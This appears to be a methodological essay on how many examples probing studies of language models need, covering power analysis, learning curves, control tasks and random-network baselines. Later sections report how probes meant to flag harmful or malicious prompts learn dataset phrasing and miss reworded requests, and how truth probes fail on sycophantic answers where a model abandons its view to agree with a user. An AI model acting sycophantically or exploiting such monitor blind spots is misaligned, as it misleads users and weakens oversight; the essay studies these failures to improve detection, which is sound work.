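| BERT and InferSent | Swapped clauses | About 4,000 | 100,153 to 1,128,961 |
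| Logistic regression and neural probe | Sentence length | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| Logistic regression and neural probe | Swapped words | None up to 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

Wherever Zhu and colleagues detected a difference, the size they recommended was between 3 and about 280 times the size that had proved sufficient. They take this as confirmation that their recommendations provide enough power. For BERT and averaged word vectors, every recommendation exceeds the 120,000 sentences that exist for the task, so they could not test any of these recommendations directly.

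The bound has little to do with this success. A training set of 384/g² examples comes with a test set a quarter as large, or 96/g². By the power formula, the comparison needs at most 7.85q/g² test examples, where q is the share on which exactly one probe is right. Since q can't exceed 1, the recommended test set is always at least 12 times as large as necessary, and about 80 times when q is 0.15. So if the pilot gap is roughly right, the recommendation will have enough power whether or not the theorem behind it holds.

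Their check of the bound itself is also weak. They plotted probe accuracies against the margins the formula gives, and all but one run fell inside. But with 256 training examples, the printed formula gives a margin of 61 points either way for BERT, so almost any result would fall inside it.

The recommended sizes for the two probe types on sentence length match the formula only if Zhu and colleagues used the whole gap there instead of half of it. Using half would have given 160,000 to 594,000 examples. For the same two probes on swapped words, they call the recommended sizes meaningless because they had found no difference to detect. A researcher planning a new study wouldn't yet know that there was no difference, and if she followed the method she would collect at least 800,000 sentences.

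Zhu and colleagues argue that researchers should find out how many examples they need instead of collecting as many as they can, and that many comparisons need fewer than the large existing datasets provide. Their measurements of statistical power support this argument well, but the dataset sizes they recommend often contradict it.

### How a pilot misleads

The recommended size is proportional to 1/g², where g is the pilot gap, so halving the gap quadruples the recommended size. The recommendations for BERT and averaged word vectors differ by a factor of 29 because the pilot gaps ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points.

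Some of this is ordinary test-set noise. The smallest pilots had 256 training and 64 test sentences. If two probes disagree on 15% of sentences, the gap measured on 64 test sentences has a standard error of 4.8 points, which is larger than the 3.4-point gap that Zhu and colleagues observed at that size. In the invented study, the 95% interval for the gap includes both 8.4 points and one point. The rule of thumb gives about 54,000 training sentences for a gap of 8.4 points and 3.8 million for a gap of one point. As the gap approaches zero, the recommended size grows without limit.

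The method also measures the gap regardless of which probe is ahead, so chance alone produces a positive gap. Two equally accurate probes that disagree on 15% of sentences would differ by an average of 3.9 points on 64 test sentences. The researcher would wrongly conclude that about a quarter of a million training sentences would be enough to show which probe is more accurate, when no number would be enough.

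Test-set noise can't easily explain the largest recommendation, 4.6 million, because it came from a pilot with 4,096 test sentences. The pilot's mean gap was only 0.9 points, yet Zhu and colleagues report at least 80% power with that many test sentences. If both figures describe the same probes, BERT and the word vectors must disagree on no more than about 4% of sentences, which would be surprising for such different models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the jump to runs in which the fitting went badly, and a few failed runs could distort an average over five seeds. Plotting the individual runs before using their average for planning would reveal this.

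Even an accurate pilot gap can be the wrong number to plan with, because the gap can change with training size. On sentence length, the gap between BERT and InferSent grew steadily from 6.5 points with 768 training examples to 19.6 points with 49,152. The recommended size therefore fell from 95,156 to 10,285, which is about a fifth of the size of the largest pilot. For other pairs, the gap could shrink or change sign with more training data, as it did on earlier tasks where the curves crossed.

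Running the main study only if the pilot looks promising adds an upward bias to the estimated gap. Suppose the true gap is three points, and the researcher puts her pilot gap into the power formula. About half of all pilots overestimate the gap, which leaves the main study with less than 80% power. The shortfall is much larger if she continues only after a significant pilot. With 200 test sentences and 30 disagreements, a gap must be at least six points to be significant. For a six-point gap, the formula gives about 320 test sentences, and a study of that size has only a 28% chance of detecting the true gap.

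Zhu and colleagues suggest an improvement that takes few extra resources. The researcher divides the pilot data into six parts and makes six runs, each with a different part for testing, another for development and the remaining four for training. Every example is then used for testing once. In a pilot of 384 sentences, this would reduce the standard error of the gap from 4.8 points to about 2, or slightly more because the training sets overlap.

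### Choosing the gap and using the pilot for the rest

Alternatively, researchers can decide which gap would matter before seeing any scores, and use the pilot only to estimate the disagreement rate. A small pilot measures that rate much better than it measures the gap. In the invented study, the disagreement rate was 15%, with a 95% interval from 10.7% to 20.6%. Detecting a gap of three points would then require between about 930 and 1,790 test examples. The interval for the gap, by contrast, included zero and so put no upper limit on the recommended size.

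This requires a reason for caring about three points rather than one or five. A monitoring system may provide a reason if, for example, a more accurate probe is worth its extra running cost only when the gain in accuracy exceeds some margin. A claim that tense is easier to read from layer 8 than from layer 4 has no such external standard. The researcher can still state the gap she planned for, and readers can judge whether a smaller one would have interested them.

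Power analysis does not show whether the training set is large enough, because it treats the two fitted probes as fixed. A study planned this way can establish very precisely that one probe beats another when both are trained on 800 sentences, even if their order would reverse at 8,000.

### Extrapolating the learning curve

To plan the training size, a researcher can fit a formula to the first part of the learning curve and read off where it is heading. Checkervarty fitted this one to 492 curves, each with at least five training sizes:

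A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/h)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the level at which the curve starts, and U is the level it approaches. The half-gain size h is the number of examples at which half of the improvement from L to U has been achieved, and k determines how steep the curve is. Solving for n shows how many examples achieve a share s of the improvement:

n = h · ( s / (1 − s) )^(1/k)

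Reaching 90% of the improvement requires 9h training conversations if k is 1, but 3h if k is 2. The median half-gain size, h, was 22 conversations for high-stakes situations and 164 for following instructions. Reaching 90% would therefore require 198 and 1,476 conversations with the flatter curve (k = 1), or 66 and 492 with the steeper one (k = 2). A pilot that measures only the first few points may not determine k well enough to choose between the two curves.

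In Sion's study of the paths a model decides against, for example, one control checked whether the probes were sensitive enough. Its score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training data grew from about 218 to 421 and then 852 items. If each doubling adds 58% as much as the previous one, as it did here, the score would reach about 0.83 after the next doubling and level off at about 0.93. If each doubling instead removes about 35% of the remaining distance to a perfect score of 1, which also fits the data, the score would reach about 0.84 after the next doubling but eventually approach 1. Three points aren't enough to show which assumption is right, but the choice hardly matters for a study twice as large.

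To compare configurations, the researcher fits a curve to each one and calculates the predicted gap at the largest training size feasible for her. She can then use the power formula to find the test size needed to detect that gap. The predicted gap is less certain than either prediction because it combines the errors of both curves, and the pilot may show no sign that the curves are about to cross. Extrapolation therefore works best for deciding whether doubling the training set again is worthwhile.

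Under Checkervarty's stopping rule, a curve has levelled off at the smallest size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. However, the measured gain between two neighbouring sizes had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 even after averaging eight draws, so the stopping point could easily shift by one step.

A researcher can't skip the pilot by borrowing a half-gain size from a study of another property. In Checkervarty's data, the property and the test set together account for 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, while the probed model, the model that wrote the training data and the level of detail in its instructions together account for less than 10%. This would suggest that sizes carry over from one model to another when the property stays the same. But in Wu and Wei's measurements for true statements, the corresponding number of labels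 was over 30 times as large for the smallest Qwen2.5 model as for the largest. Wu and Wei used harder data and a probe that reads every layer, either of which might explain why the two studies differ. Until someone tests this directly, a size borrowed from a study of the same property still needs checking on the new model.

Checkervarty asks nearly the same question as Zhu and colleagues but does not mention their method when reviewing earlier work on data requirements. The measured curve has an advantage over a bound, because a reader can see when the curve fits badly.

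### Collecting examples in stages

A researcher can label some examples, look at the result, and label more if it is unclear, instead of forecasting the size. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting larger and larger datasets until the comparison has enough power. As an illustration, they add random noise to averaged word vectors and compare probes on the noisy and original versions. On the tense task, 1,024 test sentences were enough to distinguish the two when the noise had a variance of 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed when the variance was 0.03.

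Repeated looks make false positives more likely if the researcher stops at the first p-value below 0.05, because each look is another chance to get one by luck. With five looks at equal intervals, two equally good probes will appear to differ in about 14% of studies instead of 5%. If the test set quadruples between looks, as it did in these experiments, the figure is about 20%, because most of the examples in each new test set are new and the result therefore depends less on earlier ones.

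Zhu and colleagues don't correct for repeated looks at the data, but their rule sets a strict threshold. Estimated power reaches 80% only when the observed gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.005. If a researcher stops only when she reaches that level, five looks produce a false difference in at most 2.6% of studies. The gap she reports will still tend to be too large, because she is more likely to stop when chance has inflated it.

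The simplest correction divides the 5% by the planned number of looks, so five looks each use a threshold of 1%. Methods from clinical trials lose less power. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method uses a threshold of 1.6% every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method is extremely strict at first but allows 4.1% at the last look, so a study that runs to the end loses hardly any power. All three methods require the researcher to fix the number of looks in advance and to keep the two fitted probes unchanged as the test set grows, because retraining them would mean testing a different pair at each look.

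McNemar's test allows a neater solution because it uses only the examples that exactly one probe gets right. The researcher can decide in advance how many of these disagreements she needs and keep testing examples until she has them. This doesn't increase the risk of a false result, because the number of disagreements doesn't show which probe is ahead. In the invented study, the probes disagree on 15% of examples and their accuracies differ by three points, so the disagreements split 60 to 40. Detecting that split with 80% power takes about 195 disagreements.

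If the property has two classes, exactly one probe is right whenever the two disagree, so she can run both on about 1,300 unlabelled sentences and label only the 195 or so on which they differ. This measures the gap in accuracy between the probes, but to measure either probe's own accuracy she would still have to label a random sample of the rest.

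## Comparing a probe with chance, random labels and untrained networks

Power calculations help a researcher decide which of two probes is better. To claim that layer 8 encodes past tense, she also has to compare her probe's score with one that doesn't depend on what the model has learned about tense. Guessing, random labels and untrained networks each provide such a score, but the three comparisons can lead to different conclusions depending on how many examples she has.

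### What a linear probe can fit without any signal

If the researcher replaces her 800 training labels with coin tosses, a logistic regression on 768 activations will almost certainly still be able to fit all of the random labels.

This follows from a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. It counts how many labellings of n points a flat boundary can reproduce, with one class on each side. If the boundary has to pass through the origin of an N-dimensional space, the number is

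separable labellings = 2 · Σ (n − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to N − 1

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) proves the theorem by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can also pass through the new one, tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can fall on only one side, and there is still one labelling. A probe's constant b means the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin, which is equivalent to adding a dimension, so for a probe N is the width plus one.

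There are 2ⁿ possible labellings of n examples. The share that a linear probe can fit equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads, where d is the width. For four points in a plane this is 7/8, and a straight line can reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings. At width 4,096, a linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194. In the invented study, the corresponding numbers are 769 and 1,538. With her 800 sentences, the probe fails to fit fewer than one labelling in 10¹⁸⁰. The share it can fit drops abruptly around the halfway point, from 99.99% at 1,400 sentences to less than 0.01% at 1,700.

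The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no set of N or fewer points is linearly dependent once the extra dimension is included. Activations can violate this assumption. For example, before the first layer, many sentences that end in a full stop may share the same last-token vector, and no probe can give identical vectors different labels.

Cover's halfway point applies to balanced labels unrelated to the activations. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated it for other cases, assuming normally distributed activations. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, separation remains likely up to about 3.9 examples per dimension instead of two. A real signal also raises the limit. For strong signals, according to *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*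 (2024), the limit grows roughly in proportion to the signal's strength multiplied by the width. Perfect accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show by itself whether the property is easy to read or there are few examples.

### What held-out examples catch

Probing studies report accuracy on test examples, not training examples. The probe trained on coin-toss labels will get only about half of the 200 test sentences right. Cover's theorem therefore can't explain a score of 174, provided that no test sentence is nearly a copy of a training sentence. But two problems remain when a probe has few training examples relative to its width.

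A probe's direction can vary between training sets even when its accuracy is stable. In an idealized case, two classes form spherical clouds in 768 dimensions, with centers 2.76 standard deviations apart. Two probes trained on separate sets of 800 sentences would each score about 87%, but their directions would typically differ by 48 degrees. With 20,000 sentences each, the angle would shrink to 11 degrees, while accuracy would rise by only about four points. A training set large enough to show that a property is decodable may therefore be too small to support a claim about the direction that encodes it.

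The result also depends on regularization, the penalty on large weights. If a boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best solution, as Candès and Sur explain. Each doubling of the weights and the constant leaves every answer unchanged but pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1, which lowers the training loss. The fitted probe then depends on the penalty or on when the software stops. As the weights grow, the probe gives higher probability to its wrong answers on the test set, so the loss on them grows without limit, although accuracy stays the same. Scores based on loss, including description length, are therefore especially sensitive to the penalty when the training set is small.

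### Random labels for words

Testing on held-out examples also doesn't show whether a probe has learned the task itself from information as basic as the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their experiments used ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, so the scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to parts of speech, and Barez and colleagues present it as a baseline in their 2026 survey.

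For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it was an adjective everywhere, in training and test sentences alike. The random tags have no linguistic regularity, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

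| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural probe can memorize almost any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural probe did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

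Selectivity depends on training size. Hewitt and Liang normally trained on 39,832 sentences and also tried 4,000 and 400. For parts of speech, the smaller sets made neural probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, because a probe can learn general rules from fewer examples than it needs to memorize thousands of words. For grammatical dependencies, accuracy fell a lot with the smaller sets. With no training data, selectivity is about zero because the probe scores at chance on both the linguistic task and the control task. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible probe can approach the ceiling on both tasks, which makes selectivity small again. Selectivity must therefore peak in between, so a selectivity of 26 from 39,832 sentences is not comparable with one from 400.

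Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. A linear part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity was higher there because control accuracy was six points lower, which means words are harder to identify from that layer. Voita and Titov's description length ranked the first layer higher for the same task. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts what the probe could have achieved through word identity, while under description length this improves the layer's score. Description length is appropriate for the claim that parts of speech are easy to read from a layer, and selectivity for the claim that the layer contains something about them beyond the words themselves.

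*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a more basic assumption, that control accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, less than 20 points below its score for real parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The same linear probe has a different control accuracy on each layer of ELMo, so the activations must also contribute.

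### Controls for sentences and numbers

Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of words and that its extension to sentences is less clear. A researcher testing for tense could give each main verb form a random label. But if she follows Conneau and colleagues and puts each verb form in only the training set or only the test set, accuracy on this control falls to about 50%, because the split already prevents the probe from reusing memorized labels.

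*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts control tasks to a different shortcut, an activation's position in the model's reasoning. Copying an activation into another run succeeds more often when the activation comes from early in the reasoning, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers had higher AUROC on the real labels than in the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

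Shuffling labels across all examples, as Li and Kim did, is a much weaker control because the expected held-out score is chance. Repeated shuffling shows how widely chance scores vary, and an average well above chance would indicate a leak between training and test data. But it can't show that a probe relies on word identity. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which doesn't clearly distinguish it from shuffling.

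For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets ten times and used the average error to define

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

With small training sets, the reduction in error relative to a control can give a very different result from the usual R². For example, a linear regression without a penalty might be trained on 1,600 examples, using activations of width 768 that could explain 45% of the variance given unlimited data. In an idealized normal model, overfitting nearly doubles the squared error, and the held-out R² is about −0.06, worse than predicting the average every time. The control error also nearly doubles, so the error reduction is still about 0.45. With the same probe and data, a study using R² could report that the property is absent, while a study using error reduction could report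 that it is clearly present.

### Untrained networks and the size of the probing data

To test whether the language model learned the property in training, which none of these controls shows, researchers run the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the result of this comparison depends heavily on the amount of probing data. Their recurrent networks are long out of date, but few later studies have varied the amount of probing data as systematically for both trained and untrained networks.

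They trained networks on language modelling, translation and other tasks, then fitted neural probes for parts of speech on all of the available training sentences (about 40,000), on 10% and on 1%:

| What the probe had to work with | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 81.8% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| Untrained network, first layer | 74.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Best autoencoder, first layer | 82.3% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
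| Best trained language model | 94.8% | 96.1% | 97.0% |

The language model's lead over the untrained network shrinks from 20.3 points to 3.2 as the probing data grow. The autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, scores almost eight points above the untrained network with 1% of the data but 0.7 points below it with all of the data. A researcher with 400 sentences would conclude that this kind of training teaches a network about parts of speech, but would reach the opposite conclusion with 40,000.

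Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network scrambles a sentence but preserves information about its words, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from about 1,000 candidates. The probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks had evidently preserved less information about individual words, so memorizing words can't explain why probes tagged better on them.

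Hewitt and Liang saw the same pattern with 39,832 sentences. Linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 training sentences and found a small lead over random weights for tense. The lead might have been larger with fewer training sentences.

### Testing against a hundred random networks

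A single untrained network gives one baseline score but doesn't show how much scores vary between untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

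The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of the network's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, at p < 0.05, and a simple probe scores above chance on held-out sentences. The correlations would no longer be significant after correcting for the number tested. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random networks preserve information about the input words, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment.

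The proposed test therefore compares the trained network's score T with the scores of B randomized networks:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the random networks. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself, and keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks, B. Suppose the researcher studying past tense tests 100 random networks and three of them reach 87% or more. Her p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, the smallest value possible with 100 networks. With 20 networks, the smallest is about 0.048.

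This limit matters when a study tests every layer. Dividing 5% by BERT's 12 layers gives a threshold of 0.0042, and a p-value computed from 100 random networks can't be that low. The researcher would need at least 239 networks. Alternatively, she could let T be the score of the best layer and pick the best layer of each random network in the same way. A single test would then account for the choice of layer.

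The paper applies its test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomized networks and tenfold cross-validation.

For sentiment, the paper trains linear probes on BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences, averaged over the tokens. Probes on every layer do much better than chance, but none differs significantly from probes on the random networks. The advantage over the random networks does clearly trend upward in the later layers.

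To probe for parts of speech, the paper uses 500 sentences of news text. Only the middle layers score significantly higher than the random networks, and their lead over those networks is much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. It argues that much of this information can already be read from the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random networks therefore measures only what the trained network adds.

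This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's 20-point gap at almost the same training size (about 400 sentences, compared with 450 here). The difference may come from the architecture, since a transformer adds each layer's output to the embeddings instead of replacing them. It may also come from the embeddings. The explanation in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works best if the random networks kept BERT's trained embeddings, but the paper describes them as random reinitializations of the model, which would normally randomize the embeddings too. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks had random embeddings, which scored about ten points below the best trained embeddings with 1% of the data.

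The third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random networks for this task keep the trained embeddings and have random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, probably because pieces of place names are clues to the region. Random layers reduce this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones, and the difference is about 25 standard deviations by the final layers.

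That figure is so large because the standard deviation is the spread among random networks, which must be small. It shows that the difference is real, but not that the difference is large. Most of the geographical information the probe can read is in the embeddings, before any layer has processed the name. A control with shuffled coordinates, like the one in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, would score about zero, so using it would mean crediting the whole 0.45 to the model. That would be fair if the claim were that the model's activations contain geographical information, but not if it were that the model's layers compute where places are.

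### What each comparison tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several further null models, which are systems or datasets in which the supposed finding should be absent. They answer different questions, so a probe can pass one and fail another:

| Comparison | What it leaves intact | What a higher score for the real probe supports |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | How common each class is | The activations contain something about the property |
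| Labels shuffled across examples | Activations and class sizes | The score is not luck or a leak between training and test data |
| One random label per word | Word identity | The probe does more than memorize words |
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training the model made the property easier to read |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What each token's embedding contains | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
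| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | That block contributes |
| A partly trained version of the model | Everything learned up to then | Later training contributed |

The paper also lists a random rotation of the activations as a null model. Rotating the vectors just before probing takes little compute, but it can't serve as a baseline for an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. The trained weights rotate to match and the score is exactly the same, so the p-value is always 1. The rotation is useful for testing claims about individual numbers in the activation vector, because it mixes them together.

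### The same test with more or fewer sentences

The sentiment result, which comes from a thousand sentences, doesn't show that BERT learns nothing about sentiment that a random network lacks. If the probes on the trained network and a single random network disagree on 30% of the sentences, the trained network's true lead must be about five percentage points for McNemar's test to have an 80% chance of giving a significant result. The power of the paper's own test also depends on how much the scores of the random networks vary. To support a claim of no difference, a researcher would have to show that the data rule out a lead large enough to matter, and the upward trend in the later layers is a reason to expect such a lead.

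Training size matters as well as the precision of the test. Each sentiment probe had 769 parameters and was trained on 900 sentences. By Cover's theorem, a probe with that many parameters can fit almost any labels on so few sentences. Such a probe may score far below the best its layer allows, and the shortfall may differ between trained and random networks. The paper runs each test at only one training size. Its smaller experiment, with 300 sentences, uses only a random network, so it doesn't show how the trained network's lead changes with training size.

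Zhang and Bowman's results suggest how the trained network's lead over the random one changes with the number of training examples. With very few, neither probe has learned anything, so there is no lead. The lead grows as the probe on the trained network improves, then shrinks once the probe on the random network has enough examples to use word identities. A study can therefore fail to beat random networks because it has too few examples or too many. For the same reason, the researcher can't take a baseline from a paper that used a different training size. Conneau and colleagues' random network scored higher than her probe, but with 125 times as many training sentences.

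A researcher can make the comparison between trained and random networks less ambiguous by plotting their loss-data curves together and comparing how many examples each needs to reach the same score. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the best language model reached 94.8% with about 400 sentences, while the untrained network reached only 93.8% with about 40,000. The trained network's lead of 3.2 points with all the data looks modest, but training reduced the number of labelled sentences needed to reach the same score by a factor of more than 100.

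## What more examples of the same kind cannot settle

Researchers who use a learning curve, a larger test set or a power calculation assume that further examples will resemble the ones they already have. If a surface cue such as length or punctuation happens to predict the label in those examples, adding more like them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Suppose the researcher studying past tense generates 100,000 sentences from templates, 80,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. Most of her past-tense templates contain a time phrase, such as "on the first Monday of last month", and most of her present-tense templates don't, so the past-tense sentences tend to be longer. Suppose too that the activations contain two independent, normally distributed signals, one for tense and one for length. In the template sentences, the class averages are 2 standard deviations apart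 on the tense signal and 4 apart on the length signal. The best linear probe then gives length twice the weight of tense, and its accuracy is

template sentences: Φ( (1·1 + 2·2) / √(1² + 2²) ) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%

ordinary sentences: Φ( (1·1 + 2·0) / √(1² + 2²) ) = Φ(0.45) = 67.3%

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In ordinary sentences, length is unrelated to tense, so the length signal adds only noise. A probe that ignored length would score 84.1% on both kinds of sentence.

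With 20,000 test sentences, the 95% interval runs from 98.6% to 98.9%. More template sentences would narrow it further and bring the probe's weights closer to the two-to-one ratio, but accuracy on ordinary sentences would stay at about 67%. The learning curve would level off and the probe would easily beat guessing and shuffled labels, so these checks would not reveal the problem. A classifier given only the length of each sentence would reveal it by scoring 97.7%.

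The probe improves when its training data includes sentences whose length does not predict their tense. Suppose the researcher fits the probe by linear discriminant analysis, which here weights each signal by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within the classes. Even with the same total number of training sentences, accuracy on ordinary sentences rises from 67.3% to 72.7% if a tenth of the training sentences are ordinary, and to 81.4% if half are.

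### Surface cues in real datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a cue of this kind in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Their probes read the last token, where this difference occurs. A single feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82.

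Cues can also come from phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On held-out requests from the training datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the probes recognized between 0% and 43% of the requests as harmful. These collections had no harmless requests, so part of the drop may come from a misplaced cut-off. The probes might still have ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones.

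A second experiment reveals more about what the probes had learned. A language model rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When the language model paraphrased the harmless versions of two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets, and training on more requests with the same phrasing would have reinforced that.

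Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to train probes for malicious prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. The 0.912 pools scores from many probes, and differences in their scales may account for some of the drop, but accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points. For a claim about new kinds of prompt, the relevant sample size is closer to 18 datasets than to 105,000 prompts.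 Fomin also tried reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify datasets, but none of these closed the gap.

Generated examples can introduce cues that real examples lack. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write additional spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of spam emails this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes perform worse, apparently because they began to fit the generator's style.

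### Medical facts in different styles and exams

A probe may fail on a new dataset because of the dataset's style, its topics or how its wrong answers were written. In their medical study, Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair in four writing styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang.

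The main probe was a logistic regression trained on the textbook versions of 400 facts. On the other 100 facts, its AUROC averaged 0.775 over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Intervals computed by resampling whole facts extended about 0.06 either way. For specialties, separate probes were trained on seven medical fields and tested on eight others.

| What changed | Test material | Average drop in AUROC |
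|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty | Eight unseen specialties | 0.03 |
| Writing style | The same 100 facts in three other styles | 0.10 |
| Exam | 500 questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam | 500 questions from MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

The drop for specialties is too small to be sure of. If the specialties were equally large, each comparison score would be based on only about 33 facts. The drop for writing style may be underestimated, because the study used the test facts to choose the best layer for each style, while for the other exams it kept the layer that was best on MedQA. Under three rules for choosing the layer, the style drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. So only MedMCQA clearly causes a larger drop than a change of style.

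More MedQA facts would narrow the intervals around 0.775, but they wouldn't explain why the same probe scores between 0.52 and 0.60 on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues tested one explanation by rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers are constructed. The models may also know fewer of MedMCQA's answers, in which case no probe could do well.

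The study tested whether more varied training data would help, but not whether more data would. Spreading the same 400 facts evenly over the four styles raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 on the three styles other than textbook prose, where the probe had been weakest, and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. Averaged over all four styles, however, the mixed probe scored 0.729, near the bottom of the 0.725 to 0.755 range for probes trained on a single style.

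### Truth and deception probes on new data

A probe can score well on true and false statements without having learned to detect truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements, and the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions of the statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They may have learned whether a subject and an attribute belong together, as Paris and France do. In statements without "not", that is the same as being true, so testing the probes on more of these statements could not show which of the two they had learned. Negated statements can, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together.

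One explanation for such failures, given in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), is that models encode truth differently for different tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both general and specialized truth directions. The study used about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth, such as empirical and logical truth, and 4,000 for ethical truth. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and usually did well on the other four. They scored about 0.55 on answers in which the model abandoned its own view to agree with the user.

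A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, including these sycophantic answers. More varied data helped, but it included the kind that had caused the failure. The result shows that a shared direction exists, without showing whether a probe trained on varied data would work on a kind of lie missing from that data.

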